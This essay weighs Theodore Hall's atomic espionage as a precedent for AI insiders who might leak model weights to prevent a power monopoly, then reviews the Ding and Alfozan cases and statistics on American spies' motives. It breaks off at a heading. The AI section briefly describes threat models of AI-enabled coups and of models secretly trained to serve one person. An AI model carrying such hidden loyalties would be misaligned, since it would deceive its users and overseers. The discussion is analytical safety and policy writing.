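Hall started work at the Los Alamos laboratory in 1944, aged 18. That October he went home to New York on leave, hoping to speak to a Soviet official. He didn't want to walk into the consulate, so he tried Artkino, which distributed Soviet films. Its director refused to discuss military matters and sent him to Sergei Kurnakov, who wrote about the war for a Russian-language newspaper and also worked for Soviet intelligence.

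Kurnakov wrote a report of their meeting on 23 October, which Vassiliev copied from KGB files in the 1990s (*Yellow Notebook No.1*, 2007). The two men talked about politics and education for almost an hour while Hall grew increasingly nervous. Then Hall described the bomb, explained how it worked and handed over a written account of the project with a list of its leading physicists. Kurnakov asked whether Hall understood what he was doing. Kurnakov also feared a trap, so his wife went out to check the street.

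American codebreakers later found Hall in Soviet messages. According to the US Department of Defense's *Venona Story* (2019), the US Army had been collecting encrypted Soviet diplomatic traffic since 1939, and analysts discovered that some of it concerned espionage. A cable of 12 November 1944 from New York to Moscow, published in the Wilson Center's *Venona New York KGB 1944*, gives the real names of Hall and his friend Saville Sax, who had taken a copy of the report to the Soviet consulate. Moscow assigned them cover names four days later.

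According to the cable, Kurnakov visited Hall, but according to the KGB notes, which include Kurnakov's own detailed report, Hall went to see Kurnakov. In both accounts, Hall followed Sax's advice in handing over his report, so he did not reach his decision entirely alone. The cable doesn't mention a monopoly or any other political reason.

Money does not seem to have motivated Hall. The notes for the following months record $400 for courier trips but no payment to him. The KGB was willing to pay its sources, and it offered $1,000 to Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, who refused it.

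Hall's most valuable information concerned implosion, the use of explosives to compress plutonium until it detonates. The reporters Joseph Albright and Marcia Kunstel argue in a 1997 book that Hall revealed the principle in late 1944, before Fuchs did. In Vassiliev's notes, the first courier trip to Hall was in spring 1945, after Fuchs had delivered working notes in February. Vassiliev's notes are only extracts, so an earlier trip is possible.

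Hall may have kept spying after the war. According to the Nuclear Museum, he moved to the University of Chicago and passed information about the hydrogen bomb. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him. The main evidence was the decrypted cable, and the government did not want to reveal that it could read Soviet messages.

### Hall's reasons, then and later

In 1997 Hall gave Albright and Kunstel two written statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Spy Suspect Says He Feared Nuke ‘Monopoly’ in 1944* quotes him as worrying about "the dangers of an American monopoly of atomic weapons" if a depression followed the war. He said he had planned only a brief encounter to tell a Soviet agent that the project existed, and he admitted no specific act of espionage. He was more direct a year later, telling CNN's series *Cold War* that he had decided to give the Russians atomic secrets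 because a monopoly might turn one nation into a menace like Nazi Germany.

Kurnakov's report supports part of this. When he asked why Hall would reveal American secrets, Hall answered that the Soviet Union should know about the bomb so that nobody could blackmail it at a peace conference. But Hall also called the Soviet Union "the only country that could be trusted with such a terrible thing". In the 1997 statements quoted by the newspaper, Hall expresses the fear of a monopoly but not this trust in the Soviet Union.

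Hall's claim that he wanted only limited contact is also hard to reconcile with the report. He told Kurnakov he knew that the Soviet Union was already working on such a weapon, offered to meet again to discuss the progress of the experiments, and said he could get details from outside his own division if necessary.

Neither source is fully reliable, because Hall was remembering events from more than fifty years earlier and Kurnakov had reason to make a new source sound devoted. Still, Hall most likely had both motives. He feared monopoly in general, and his sympathies led him to choose the Soviet Union as the country to break it. He had belonged to the Young Communist League but had cooled towards it because he found its leaders narrow-minded, so he wasn't simply a party loyalist.

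### The argument and how it fared

Without the sympathy for one side, Hall's argument has four premises:

1. A monopoly on a decisive technology invites abuse.
2. A rival with the same capability would deter that abuse.
3. An insider can give the rival that capability.
4. No lawful route would achieve the same result.

Hall had some reason to fear that the United States would abuse a monopoly on the bomb. He had grown up in the Depression and seen a slump help bring a dictatorship to power in Germany. But he was guessing how a future American government would behave. The United States was the only country with the bomb from July 1945 to August 1949. It destroyed two Japanese cities in the first weeks but never used the bomb against the Soviet Union.

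Some people did want to exploit the American nuclear monopoly. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a proposal for managing advanced AI with ideas from nuclear deterrence, recalls that even Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union. Four years of restraint by one government is modest evidence against Hall's fear, because a worse government with a longer monopoly might have behaved differently.

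Hall's defenders can point out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. According to ScheerPost's *The Un-Oppenheimer* (2024), the journalist Dave Lindorff argues in a book on Hall that Hall and Fuchs made possible mutually assured destruction, in which neither side dares to attack because the other could destroy it in return. The long peace between the nuclear powers fits this claim, but the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how easily it might have ended, and nobody can know how the Cold War would have gone if the Soviet Union had got the bomb later.

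Breaking the monopoly also had downsides. Haynes and Klehr (2017) judge in *Venona* that espionage made Stalin's diplomacy bolder, because he knew the American monopoly would soon end. North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval in June 1950, ten months after the first Soviet test, though it is hard to establish how much the bomb influenced him. Hall could have been more suspicious of Stalin even in 1944. When Kurnakov asked him about the 1939 Soviet pact with Hitler, Hall said he had come to terms with it. The case for a balance of power assumes that any government might abuse a monopoly, but Hall seems to have worried only about the United States.

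Historians disagree about how much insiders' secrets sped up the Soviet bomb. Haynes and Klehr think espionage gave the Soviet Union the bomb several years sooner and at much lower cost, while David Holloway estimates that it saved a year or two. Russian officials have preferred to stress their own scientists' work. In The Moscow Times' *Ex KGB*, Vyacheslav Trubnikov, a senior intelligence official, said that a bomb wasn't something a person could copy just by looking at it.

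These judgements concern the spies together, and Hall's own contribution was smaller. The MIT Press Reader's *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* says historians would rank either Fuchs or Hall as the most important Soviet nuclear spy. But Fuchs supplied much of the same information, and the CIA's *Project SOLO and Seborers* describes Hall as the third Soviet agent identified at Los Alamos. Hall's reports probably helped Soviet scientists, who had to worry about deception, to check what Fuchs had told them. Without Hall, the monopoly would probably still have ended at about the same time. He couldn't have allowed for this because he didn't know about the other spies.

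The premise about lawful routes is stronger than it looks today. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb, and they refused. If Bohr couldn't persuade them, a 19-year-old had little chance. Hall could have left the project, as Joseph Rotblat did that winter, but leaving would not have ended the monopoly. But Hall acted nine months before the first bomb test, and nothing in Kurnakov's report suggests that he had tried anything else first. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the terms, but the proposal shows that Hall had decided the matter himself before governments had seriously discussed it.

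### The fear of concentrated control over AI

The modern version of the argument starts from the possibility that advanced AI could give a few people power that nobody else could check. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought point out that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and many others, who can refuse. AI systems could replace these people. The danger would be greatest if a small group had exclusive access to the best models, or if someone had secretly trained widely used systems to serve one person.

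In "Superintelligence Strategy", the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang focus mostly on states. They argue that a country that alone possessed superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental work, could gain a "strategic monopoly" and leave its rivals at its mercy. AI surveillance might make a totalitarian government impossible to remove, and the country's lead might last indefinitely. Such a lasting lead would make the insider's case more urgent than Hall's, since the American monopoly on the bomb was always going to end.

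An insider who combined these fears might decide to give the model to somebody else, though neither group of researchers recommends this. Davidson and colleagues want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties under agreed rules, audit models for secret loyalties and improve security. Hendrycks and colleagues want to protect model weights and list preventing "ideological leaks" among the hard problems of information security. They reject even the lawful open release of advanced American weights.

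Hendrycks and colleagues also disagree with Hall about what deters a monopolist. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, if one state tried to achieve dominance through AI, its rivals would disrupt the project. They would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, and attack data centres if necessary. Each state would expect this and hold back. A rival needs only the ability to interfere, so it could deter the leader even if it were well behind in AI. If this is right, insiders don't need to give secrets to a rival to prevent a monopoly.

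It may even be dangerous. Their example of how such a conflict could escalate puts stolen weights on the same step as covert attacks on training runs, one step above ordinary espionage. A government that discovered a theft might not believe that an idealist had acted without orders.

This kind of deterrence may not work, because governments would have to notice a dangerous project in time and roughly agree on what counts as one. It also offers little protection against a coup at home, because a foreign government may learn of the plot too late or prefer the plotters. Giving that government the weights wouldn't protect the country's citizens either. An employee who found evidence that a model had secret loyalties would do more good by getting the evidence to legislators, courts or the public, who might be able to stop the plot.

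### Why a model is not like a bomb

Hall gave the Soviet Union knowledge that it could use only after finding uranium, building reactors and employing thousands of people for years. Someone who receives model weights needs only enough computers to run the model, and can pass on identical copies. Hall's secrets were closer to algorithmic insights, which are also of little use without engineers and equipment.

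An AI insider also has many more possible recipients to choose from. In 1944 only a few governments could have built a bomb. A model could go to a competing company, a foreign state or everyone with an internet connection, and each would weaken a different monopoly. A competing company might offer customers another choice while leaving the same government in control of both companies. A foreign state might balance another state but also use the model against its own people.

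Owning the same model as a rival also does not amount to deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by being able to retaliate after it. If AI turned out to favour the attacker, two states with the same model might each want to strike first. They might also be unequal. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that national power will depend on the number of AI chips as well as the quality of the systems. A state with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of the same model.

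The original developer will also keep improving its model, so one theft gives a rival parity for perhaps a few months. The insider would have to keep stealing to maintain it, and would come to resemble an ordinary spy. Something like this happened to Hall, if he really expected only one brief meeting.

The most serious objection is that parity may speed up a race. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that governments competing for superintelligence would accept a double-digit percentage chance of losing control of it rather than fall behind. They contrast this with the three-in-a-million limit that the physicist Arthur Compton set on the risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. A developer that loses its lead to a theft may feel that it can no longer delay a release for more testing.

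The nuclear record offers some support, since Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb five months after the first Soviet atomic test. A defender of the leak could answer that the leading competitor may race even when it is far ahead, and that competitors might slow down once neither can expect to win. That could happen if both understood the danger and could check on each other, but a secret theft makes it harder for them to build trust.

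### One rival or everyone

Passing a model to one rival keeps it away from most criminals and terrorists, at least while the recipient guards it. But the insider has to choose the recipient and trust it, as Hall trusted the Soviet Union. If the recipient overtakes the original developer, the insider may have helped create a new monopoly.

Secrecy also works against deterrence, because a rival's capability can restrain a government only if that government knows about it. The Soviet Union did not announce its 1949 test, which the United States detected from radioactive traces in the air. For most of the previous four years, American leaders had acted on the belief that their monopoly was secure, so Hall's help to the Soviet Union could not have deterred them during that time.

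An insider who leaks publicly doesn't have to choose which rival to help, and everyone learns of the leak at once, including people who could prepare defences. Someone who believes that information should be free would also choose a public leak. But Hendrycks and colleagues want states both to deter one another and to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors, whom threats may not restrain. A public leak would defeat the second aim. It might also spread power unevenly, since the companies and governments with the most chips could make the most use of the files.

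For an insider concerned only about monopoly, leaking a model publicly is more consistent than giving it to one rival, but it is probably more dangerous if the model could help people make weapons. The premise of a monopoly is doubtful at present, because several companies compete at the frontier and open-weight models are close behind. An employee might believe that one company is about to pull far ahead, but that is a forecast, and the employee most alarmed by it is the most likely to act, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

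### Has an AI insider done this?

No AI insider is publicly known to have passed weights or secrets to a rival to prevent a monopoly. The people who leaked LLaMA and miqu have never explained why, and they released the models to everyone. Some current and former employees have acted on the same fear lawfully, by arguing publicly against concentrated power.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has done it. A thief who helps one chosen recipient has good reason to stay silent, and so does the recipient. American codebreakers had identified Hall by 1950, but the public learned of the cable only in 1995, more than fifty years after he met Kurnakov.

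## Loyalty to another state: the Ding and Alfozan cases

Theodore Hall's sympathy for the Soviet Union helped him decide who should get the secrets. In two recent cases, US officials have suggested that an engineer at an AI company was helping another country. A jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets to benefit China, but the judge later overturned the convictions that depended on a benefit to the Chinese government. Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer whom OpenAI has since dismissed, faces a charge of bugging a conference room. Nobody has proved loyalty to another state in either case. Ding seems mainly to have wanted to be a successful founder, and too little is public about Alfozan to say what his motive was, if he did it.

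### Ding's years at Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) gives the fullest public chronology. Its contents are allegations, and the jury accepted the central ones but didn't rule on every detail.

According to the indictment, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account on 21 May 2022. Just over three weeks later, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese technology company, emailed him about becoming its chief technology officer. The job paid 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus an annual bonus and stock. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he met investors on Rongshu's behalf. He kept copying files periodically until 2 May 2023. By the end of that month he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, which planned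 to build software for managing large clusters of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that trains and funds start-ups, accepted Zhisuan, and an affiliate invested in return for a 7% stake. In November 2023 Ding pitched the company to investors in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) portrays him on stage, hoping to become an entrepreneur. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial*, he told investors that he was one of only ten people in the world who could replicate Google's AI supercomputing products. According to a Zhisuan document from the same month, the company just needed to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform before developing one suited to China.

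Google first became suspicious in December, when it noticed Ding uploading more files while he was in China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. He didn't mention the two companies or the more than 1,000 files he had copied earlier. Six days later he booked a one-way ticket to Beijing, and on 26 December he resigned.

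Google then learned of the investor pitch, cut off Ding's access and found the earlier copying in its records of his network activity. It also found camera footage of a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office while Ding was in China. The colleague said Ding had asked for this. The FBI searched Ding's home on 6 January 2024, the day before his flight, and arrested him in March.

The stolen material described Google's custom AI chips, the systems that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. It was closer to algorithmic insights and didn't include model weights. The government counted 1,255 documents, an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. The trial concerned 105 of the documents.

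### From fourteen convictions to seven

Prosecutors charged Ding with theft of trade secrets in March 2024. In February 2025 they added economic espionage, which carries up to 15 years in prison per count, compared with 10 for theft of trade secrets. To prove economic espionage, they had to show that he stole the secrets intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body it controlled. They divided the material into seven categories and charged one count of each crime per category.

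Ding asked the judge, Vince Chhabria, to dismiss the espionage charges because no foreign government had sponsored the theft. Chhabria refused because the law doesn't require a government's involvement, Courthouse News reported. But he had doubts about the case early on, saying in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Two months later he called it "dubious" that Ding had been trying to benefit China and not himself.

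At the trial in January 2026, the defence argued that Ding had never used, shared or tried to sell the files. His lawyer, Grant Fondo, also said they weren't trade secrets, because more than 160,000 Google employees could open many of them and some had no confidentiality notice. This is hard to reconcile with the indictment's claim that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose work involved them. Prosecutors replied that Ding uploaded more documents when investors asked for more technical detail. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports testimony that the files would let Ding skip much of a design process that had taken Google over ten years. The jury convicted him on all fourteen counts.

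The timing of the evidence then became a problem for the espionage convictions. Ding did most of the copying between May 2022 and spring 2023, but the evidence about the Chinese government dated from September to December 2023. Chhabria found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in the autumn.

Prosecutors answered that Ding could have planned from the start to work with Chinese state bodies. They also pointed out that he had downloaded the files from his personal account to his laptop in December 2023, when he was already looking for government customers. Chhabria told them they had never presented the December download to the jury as a theft. Fondo said prosecutors could have fixed this "with a few sentences" at trial. The espionage case may therefore have failed partly because of how prosecutors argued it.

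On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and left the theft convictions in place. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the ruling, in which Chhabria saw no indication that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding meant to give it trade secrets. The evidence merely suggested that by late 2023 Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

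On 1 September Chhabria sentenced him to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gives the fine as $2,500, while Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) gives it as $25,000.

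Ding is appealing his theft convictions, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*, and the Justice Department is appealing the acquittal. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. It said Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in or benefited from a significant theft of trade secrets. China's commerce ministry objected the next day and said the country's achievements in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets, ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reports. The sanctions add little evidence about Ding's motives, because the State Department didn't have to prove its claims to a jury.

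### Patriot or entrepreneur?

The best evidence for patriotism is in documents Ding wrote or circulated in late 2023. In his application to a talent programme in Shanghai, he said his product would help raise China's computing infrastructure to an international level. The Chinese state runs many such programmes, which offer salaries, research funds or laboratories to people who bring expertise from abroad. A presentation for investors cited national policies that encouraged home-grown AI, and an internal memo contained a plan to sell services to government agencies and universities. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding also intended to help two state-controlled entities with an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

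Ding may have been sincere, but a founder who wanted the money would have written much the same. An American start-up applying for a defence grant usually promises to strengthen the United States, and few people would take that as proof of the founder's patriotism. These documents also came months after most of the copying, so they are weak evidence of why he began copying.

The evidence for ambition starts earlier. Rongshu's offer arrived within weeks of the first copies, and within a year Ding had moved on to a company in which he would own a large share. The salary Rongshu offered, about $178,000 a year, was not obviously more than Google pays an experienced engineer, so the title and the stock may have mattered more. Even the prosecution's closing argument was largely about ambition. The prosecutor said Ding "wanted more from himself than what his knowledge and experience could get him".

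Ding's choice of China doesn't show whether he acted out of loyalty. He was born there and may well have been pleased to help the country catch up, but he also had commercial reasons to go. US export controls limited Chinese companies' access to the best chips, so they would have paid well for software that got more out of the chips they had. A copy of Google's platform would also have been much harder to sell in California, where Google could have noticed it and sued.

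The espionage charge did not require loyalty to China. Someone who steals secrets to sell to a foreign government purely for profit can be guilty of economic espionage without caring about the country, while someone who loves the country may be innocent of it if they steal for a private company with no thought of the government. So neither the jury's verdict nor the acquittal shows how Ding felt about China. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* rightly points out that a commercial recipient in China is not the Chinese government, but it also says prosecutors failed to prove Ding was "working for China", which the law does not require.

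On this evidence, Ding doesn't fit the definition of an ideologically motivated insider. He broke the rules mainly to advance his career, and whatever patriotism he felt was probably secondary. His methods also suggest that he was improvising a business. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that the August ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". He also presented himself on stage as the head of a rival company while he still worked at Google, which a foreign intelligence service would presumably have advised against.

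### The recording device at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found a listening device wrapped in toilet paper. According to an FBI affidavit quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026), the device was attached to the back of a television in a conference room where executives discussed confidential research, product plans and business opportunities. They also used the room to brief government officials.

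OpenAI said it used its own AI models to identify the device and its origin, and concluded that a particular employee had planted it a few days earlier. It referred the matter to the FBI. A hidden camera then recorded Alfozan allegedly checking the device. A model's conclusion is only a lead, so a trial would depend on footage and records that a jury can examine.

Alfozan, 35, had worked on OpenAI's product team since July 2025, and before that at Meta. The FBI arrested him on 9 October. He appeared in court four days later without entering a plea, which is normal because federal defendants usually plead only after a formal indictment.

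Alfozan faces a single charge, of using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications. He is not charged with economic espionage or acting as a foreign agent. Prosecutors could prove the charge without showing why he did it or who would have received the recordings. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said that Alfozan was trying to capture sensitive conversations about OpenAI's superintelligence technology, but that doesn't establish who the recordings were for. A foreign state might want them, but so might a competitor or an investor seeking early news about a company that was preparing to sell its shares.

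OpenAI said early on that it had no indication that weights, source code or customer data had been stolen. That is consistent with the alleged method, because a microphone in a meeting room can't copy a model.

Later allegations suggest a foreign connection. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports that Alfozan was in contact with the Saudi royal family and preparing to leave the United States. Prosecutors also allege that his wife and infant son flew to Saudi Arabia in October on business-class tickets bought by a Saudi military official.

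If true, this is suspicious, and investigators should look into it. But the allegations don't show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked Alfozan to plant a device. The royal family has thousands of members, many of them in business or government, so contact with one could be social or commercial. The official might be a relative or a friend. If the family left after Alfozan's arrest, a mother taking her baby home would be unremarkable. The content of the messages would be much better evidence than the recipient's title.

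*Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (Combs, 2026) reports that Alfozan was free on bond by 25 November and that his lawyer "looks forward" to defending the case. When deciding on release, a court mainly considers whether the defendant will return for trial and whether release would endanger anyone, so release on bond doesn't mean that a judge thinks the evidence is weak. An allegation that a defendant planned to leave the country is a reason to hold them, but it is little evidence that they committed the crime. Alfozan is presumed innocent, and no court has yet tested the evidence against him.

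### Nationality, family, affection, recruitment and pressure

Nationality is a legal status and family ties are relationships with particular people, so neither shows how someone feels about a government. Many people emigrate because they dislike the government they grew up under. Reporters and officials often fail to separate nationality and family ties from loyalty, which makes the evidence in cases like these look stronger than it is.

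People can feel affection for a country they have never lived in. A state recruits someone when it asks for their help and they agree, perhaps only for money. It pressures someone when it threatens them or a person they love, and someone who gives in may hate the government they are helping.

An insider who helps another state would be ideologically motivated only if he acted out of affection for that state or political belief. The table separates what is established about Ding and Alfozan from what is alleged or unknown.

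| | Ding | Alfozan |
|---|---|---|
| Nationality | Chinese | Saudi, according to the FBI |
| Family ties | Played no reported part in the case | Prosecutors allege that his wife and son flew to Saudi Arabia in October |
| Affection for the country | He wrote of helping China in a funding application; whether he meant it is unknown | Unknown |
| Recruitment by a state | Not proven; he applied to a state programme himself, and the judge saw no sign that his colleagues were affiliated with the government | Not charged; the alleged royal contact and tickets could fit recruitment but don't establish it |
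| Pressure from a state | None reported | None reported |

Ding's application to a talent programme shows that he wanted the state's support, which is different from a state seeking out an engineer and asking for secrets. These programmes can tempt people to bring their employer's documents, and US prosecutors describe them in roughly those terms. But an engineer can join one and bring only skill and experience, and other countries also pay scientists to come home.

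For Alfozan, the alleged tickets could fit several of the categories. A state might buy them to reward a recruit, or to keep control of someone by bringing their family within its reach. A friend might also have bought them as a favour. The purchase alone isn't enough to show which explanation is right.

An older case shows why nationality is a poor substitute for evidence of recruitment. In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter manager, of secretly acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said the Saudis paid him with a luxury watch and several hundred thousand dollars. Abouammo was a US citizen, so an employer that watched only its Saudi staff would have missed him.

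The distinctions also affect what an employer can usefully do. It can ask people to report approaches from foreign officials, and it can forbid undisclosed second jobs, a rule that Ding broke twice. Employees under pressure will probably keep the threat secret unless they can tell someone at the company without losing their job. An employer can do little about affection for a country, and has little reason to try, since most people who feel it never steal anything. US clearance rules likewise treat allegiance and foreign ties separately. Divided loyalties have motivated many convicted American spies, but we can't tell from convictions how many people with similar feelings never gave away secrets.

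### China's fears about its own researchers

Chinese officials worry about the same thing. In early 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information about China's progress, and that the United States might detain an executive and use the case as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway had to report their plans in advance and brief the authorities when they came back.

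Later that winter The Information reported that DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers, had restricted some employees' foreign travel, and that its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while it reviewed the company's sale to Meta. The Manus restriction differs somewhat because it concerned control of a company and its staff more than what a traveller might say.

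These are press reports, and the Chinese government has not published rules that would show how many people the limits cover. The people concerned are mostly Chinese nationals who live and work in China, so if the reports are right, officials don't assume that nationality guarantees loyalty. They worry about recruitment, careless talk and a foreign state putting pressure on a detained executive, much as American officials worry about engineers in California.

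The American and Chinese fears may also reinforce each other. If a Chinese researcher cancels a trip to California on official advice, American colleagues may wonder what the researcher has to hide. When the United States prosecutes a Chinese engineer, Beijing has another reason to tell its experts to stay at home. Fair or not, Chhabria's suspicion that prosecutors would have treated another country differently would support such advice.

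DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main models, so an employee who travels abroad can't give away much by handing those over. Its travel restrictions make more sense as protection for unpublished methods, future plans and details of the company's chip supply. They would do little to stop an employee from sending the same information electronically from inside the country.

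## What motivated American spies from 1947 to 2015

Two cases like Ding's and Alfozan's can't show how often loyalty to another country leads people to betray secrets. The fullest public data are on American spies. In *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*, Katherine Herbig (2017) analysed 209 of them for PERSEREC, the Pentagon's personnel security research centre. She found that, compared with earlier spies, a smaller share of those since 1990 had spied mainly for money and a larger share out of "divided loyalties", a commitment to another country or cause that they put before the United States.

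Much of the apparent growth in ideological motives may come from who got caught and which offences the study included. If the growth is real, any employer with valuable secrets has a reason to care.

### How coders assigned a motive

The database covers only US citizens, most of them convicted of espionage or a related offence. It also includes people who defected, killed themselves before trial or pleaded guilty to a lesser offence, provided the evidence of spying was clear. Herbig divided the spies into three cohorts by the year they began spying: 68 between 1947 and 1979, 74 in the 1980s, and 67 between 1990 and 2015.

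The information comes mostly from open sources such as newspapers, books and court papers. Over many years, several coders used a detailed codebook to record each person's motives and rank them if there was more than one. They didn't interview the spies. Herbig calls the ranking "necessarily a subjective judgment". She prefers evidence from the time of the crime, but for some people the only evidence is a justification they gave after their arrest.

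Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman born in Taiwan, collected American defence secrets for China. Herbig ranks money first among his motives, then loyalty to China, then the thrill of a double life. Another researcher classifying the case might have put loyalty first. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who sold secrets to the Soviet Union, said he did it for the money because having it showed he wasn't a failure, so his motive could be classified as money or ego.

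Divided loyalties also differ somewhat from ideology. Shamai Leibowitz, an FBI contract linguist, gave a blogger transcripts of wiretaps on the Israeli embassy. He told the judge that he had acted out of idealism and in the best interests of the American people. Someone who breaks the rules because they think it will help their own country isn't obviously putting another country or cause before it. An AI researcher who leaked documents to warn the public would be just as hard to classify.

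### The main motives

Each person has one main motive, which is either their only motive or the one the coders ranked first.

| Main motive | Began 1947–1979 (68 people) | Began 1980–1989 (74 people) | Began 1990–2015 (67 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | 30 (44%) | 47 (63%) | 25 (37%) |
| Divided loyalties | 15 (22%) | 13 (18%) | 24 (35%) |
| Disgruntlement | 12 (17%) | 5 (7%) | 10 (15%) |
| Ingratiation (pleasing a friend, relative or handler) | 5 (7%) | 7 (9%) | 7 (10%) |
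| Coercion, thrills or recognition | 6 (9%) | 2 (3%) | 1 (1%) |

Herbig got some of these percentages by adding rounded figures, so they can be a point too low. For example, 24 of 67 is closer to 36%.

Coercion was the main motive for five people before 1980 and for nobody since. Herbig attributes this to foreign intelligence services losing their two best threats. They could no longer threaten an American's relatives in Eastern Europe after the Berlin Wall fell, and being exposed as gay became less frightening as society grew more tolerant.

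The summary of Herbig's study has quite different figures for the years since 1990, giving 28% for money and 22% for divided loyalties. These are shares of motives, although the summary presents them as shares of people. The 67 people had 134 motives, 30 of which were divided loyalties. Since nobody can have the same motive twice, divided loyalties were a motive for 30 of the 67 people (45%), and money was a motive for 37 (55%).

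Main motives are a better measure of change than the 45% figure. Coders recorded about 1.5 motives per person for the earliest cohort and 2.0 for the latest, so counting every motive would make most of them appear to have become more common.

A motive also doesn't explain why someone starts spying at a particular time. At least 68 of the 209 reportedly had debt problems before they began, and some were going through a divorce or a conflict at work. But the study didn't compare them with colleagues who had similar troubles and never spied, so it can't show how much such troubles raise the risk.

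### How certain is the rise?

Before 1990, 28 of 142 people (20%) spied mainly from divided loyalties, compared with 24 of 67 (36%) since then. The difference is about 16 percentage points. The usual 95% interval for a difference between two proportions is

0.16 ± 1.96 × √(0.36 × 0.64/67 + 0.20 × 0.80/142) = 0.16 ± 0.13

or roughly 3 to 29 points. The rise could therefore be trivial or very large, even if every code is correct.

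The uncertainty is greater than this, because the formula treats the spies as a random sample of independent people whose motives are known. If the coders had given three of the 24 a different main motive, the interval would include zero. Spies also recruit each other, and at least six of those who began after 1990 belonged to La Red Avispa ("the Wasp Network"), a Cuban intelligence network in Florida. If all six are among the 24, counting the network as one case lowers the recent share to 19 of 62, or 31%, and the interval again includes zero. The earlier cohorts also included spy rings, but the best known, John Walker's, sold secrets for money, so counting it as one case would narrow the gap further.

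Herbig considered the numbers too small for anything beyond simple comparisons and didn't calculate an interval.

### Classic spies and other offenders

Herbig suggests three reasons for the rise: travel and the internet help people keep up foreign ties, more people with such ties hold sensitive jobs, and the database now covers more kinds of offence. If the third is right, part of the rise comes from a change in what the database counts.

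In classic espionage, someone passes government secrets, usually classified ones, to a foreign government. It accounts for about 95% of the cases that began before 1990 but only 78% of those since (52 of 67 people). Of the other 15 people, eleven acted as unregistered agents of a foreign government and four broke export controls. Herbig also counts the seven people who leaked secrets as classic spies. Economic espionage can't explain the rise in other offences, because the only such case in her main count of offence types belongs to the earliest cohort.

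An appendix lists all 209 people with the date they began and the country they helped, but not their motives. The table therefore cannot be recalculated for classic spies alone, but limits can be calculated. If all 15 other offenders since 1990 acted mainly from divided loyalties, only 9 of the 52 classic spies did, or 17%. If none of the 15 did, the figure is 24 of 52, or 46%. For the years before 1990, the same calculation gives 15% to 21%. So the share of classic spies who acted mainly from divided loyalties may have more than doubled or not risen at all.

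The case descriptions suggest something in between. Five of the eleven foreign agents belonged to the Cuban network, and others worked for the Iraqi, Syrian and North Korean intelligence services. If about eight of the 15 were mainly loyalists, which is only a guess, 31% of recent classic spies acted from divided loyalties. That would be a rise of 10 to 16 points, so the share probably still increased.

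The eleven foreign agents are not very relevant to an employer. None held a security clearance, and several spied on immigrant communities. Mohamad Soueid, for example, sympathised with the Syrian government and helped its intelligence services identify Syrians in the United States who were protesting against Bashar al-Assad. He didn't betray an employer's secrets.

### Only the spies who were caught

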